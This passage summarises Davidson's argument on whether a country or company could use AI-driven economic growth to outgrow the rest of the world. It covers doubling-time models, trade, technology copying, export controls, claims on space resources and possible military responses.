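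| Years since the leader began | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's advantage | Advantage with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 4.5 | 64 | 16 | 4 times | 2.4 times |
| 5.25 | 512 | 45 | 11 times | 3.4 times |
| 5.625 | 4,096 | 91 | 45 times | 6.7 times |

If the doubling time halved only after every five doublings, the leader's advantage at 5.25 years would be a factor of 2.4 instead of 11, even without copying. Nobody has data precise enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

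Copying the leader's technology slows the growth of the gap but doesn't close it, and it helps less and less once output doubles faster than the follower can copy. To catch up, the follower has to grow faster than the leader, which trade could make possible. Suppose that at year 3 the leader produces 8 units and the follower 4, and both have technology that lets them build enough factories to double their output every six months. If the leader's companies build a quarter of their new factories in the follower's country, then after six months the leader produces 14 units and the follower 10. After a year they produce 24.5 and 23.5.

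The leader's companies would still own many of those factories. But the factories would be in the follower's territory and subject to its laws, and its government could seize them in a conflict.

Growth must also stop eventually, if only because energy or space runs out. If the leader reaches the limit first and does nothing with its advantage, the follower reaches it a year later and the gap disappears. The lead becomes lasting dominance only if the leader uses it before then, for example by disarming the follower or claiming resources the follower needs.

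### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out Davidson's argument that a country might become dominant without attacking anyone. In the example above, both countries follow the same path at different times. In his basic model they all start together, and larger economies grow faster because they can put more output back into growth. If a country starts with output Y₀, its output at time t is

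Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the overall speed. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, acting as a single economy, has 40%. By the time the country has grown tenfold, it has 86% of the total. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

The model leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, the larger trading bloc grows faster, whatever the size of its members. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. He finds it plausible that AI could raise the United States above half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A comparable rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. The United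 States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country can make everything it needs. A leading country that cut off trade might have to reinvent ASML's scanners, and Davidson imagines its output temporarily falling to a third of its previous level. He thinks the country might accept that if its economy would soon double every year or faster. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

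The hardest condition to meet is stopping others from copying the leader's technology. A government would have to keep its own companies from selling AI services, robots and chips that foreign buyers could learn from, even though those sales would make the country richer. Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread by default. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable if it directed German workers in German factories, and the first self-copying robots might be built there too. He can imagine a government blocking this spread after a small group had staged a coup, or an American-led alliance keeping the technology from authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls.

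A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought copying would become much harder once AI replaced human researchers, because no employees would be left to leak secrets or spy for a rival. The commenter argued that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or possibly months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. A country of five million that imports its chips would find that last condition hard to meet. The argument about copying is also weaker for robots than for software, because a buyer can take a robot apart.

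Members of a winning alliance might worry about being left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises enforced by AI might reassure them, and a single country wouldn't have this problem.

He also describes how a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output could claim 90% of the energy and materials in the solar system, and others could then no longer catch up just by matching its technology. A country with 60% would probably get only about 60%, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

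A single company would find this much harder. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and a nine-month lead, it would have to double its capital every month to reach $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson considered the company's success unlikely but "strikingly plausible", and later raised his estimate because AI might be far beyond human level by the time the company started building.

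Davidson calls his analysis speculative and says he doesn't know whether his argument holds despite the objection about copying. He also deliberately leaves out military intervention, which may be the largest gap. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and that industrial capacity can be turned into weapons. Rivals can foresee this too, so a nuclear-armed country that expected its share of world output to fall from 40% to 2% would have a strong reason to threaten the leader early, while its threats still worked.
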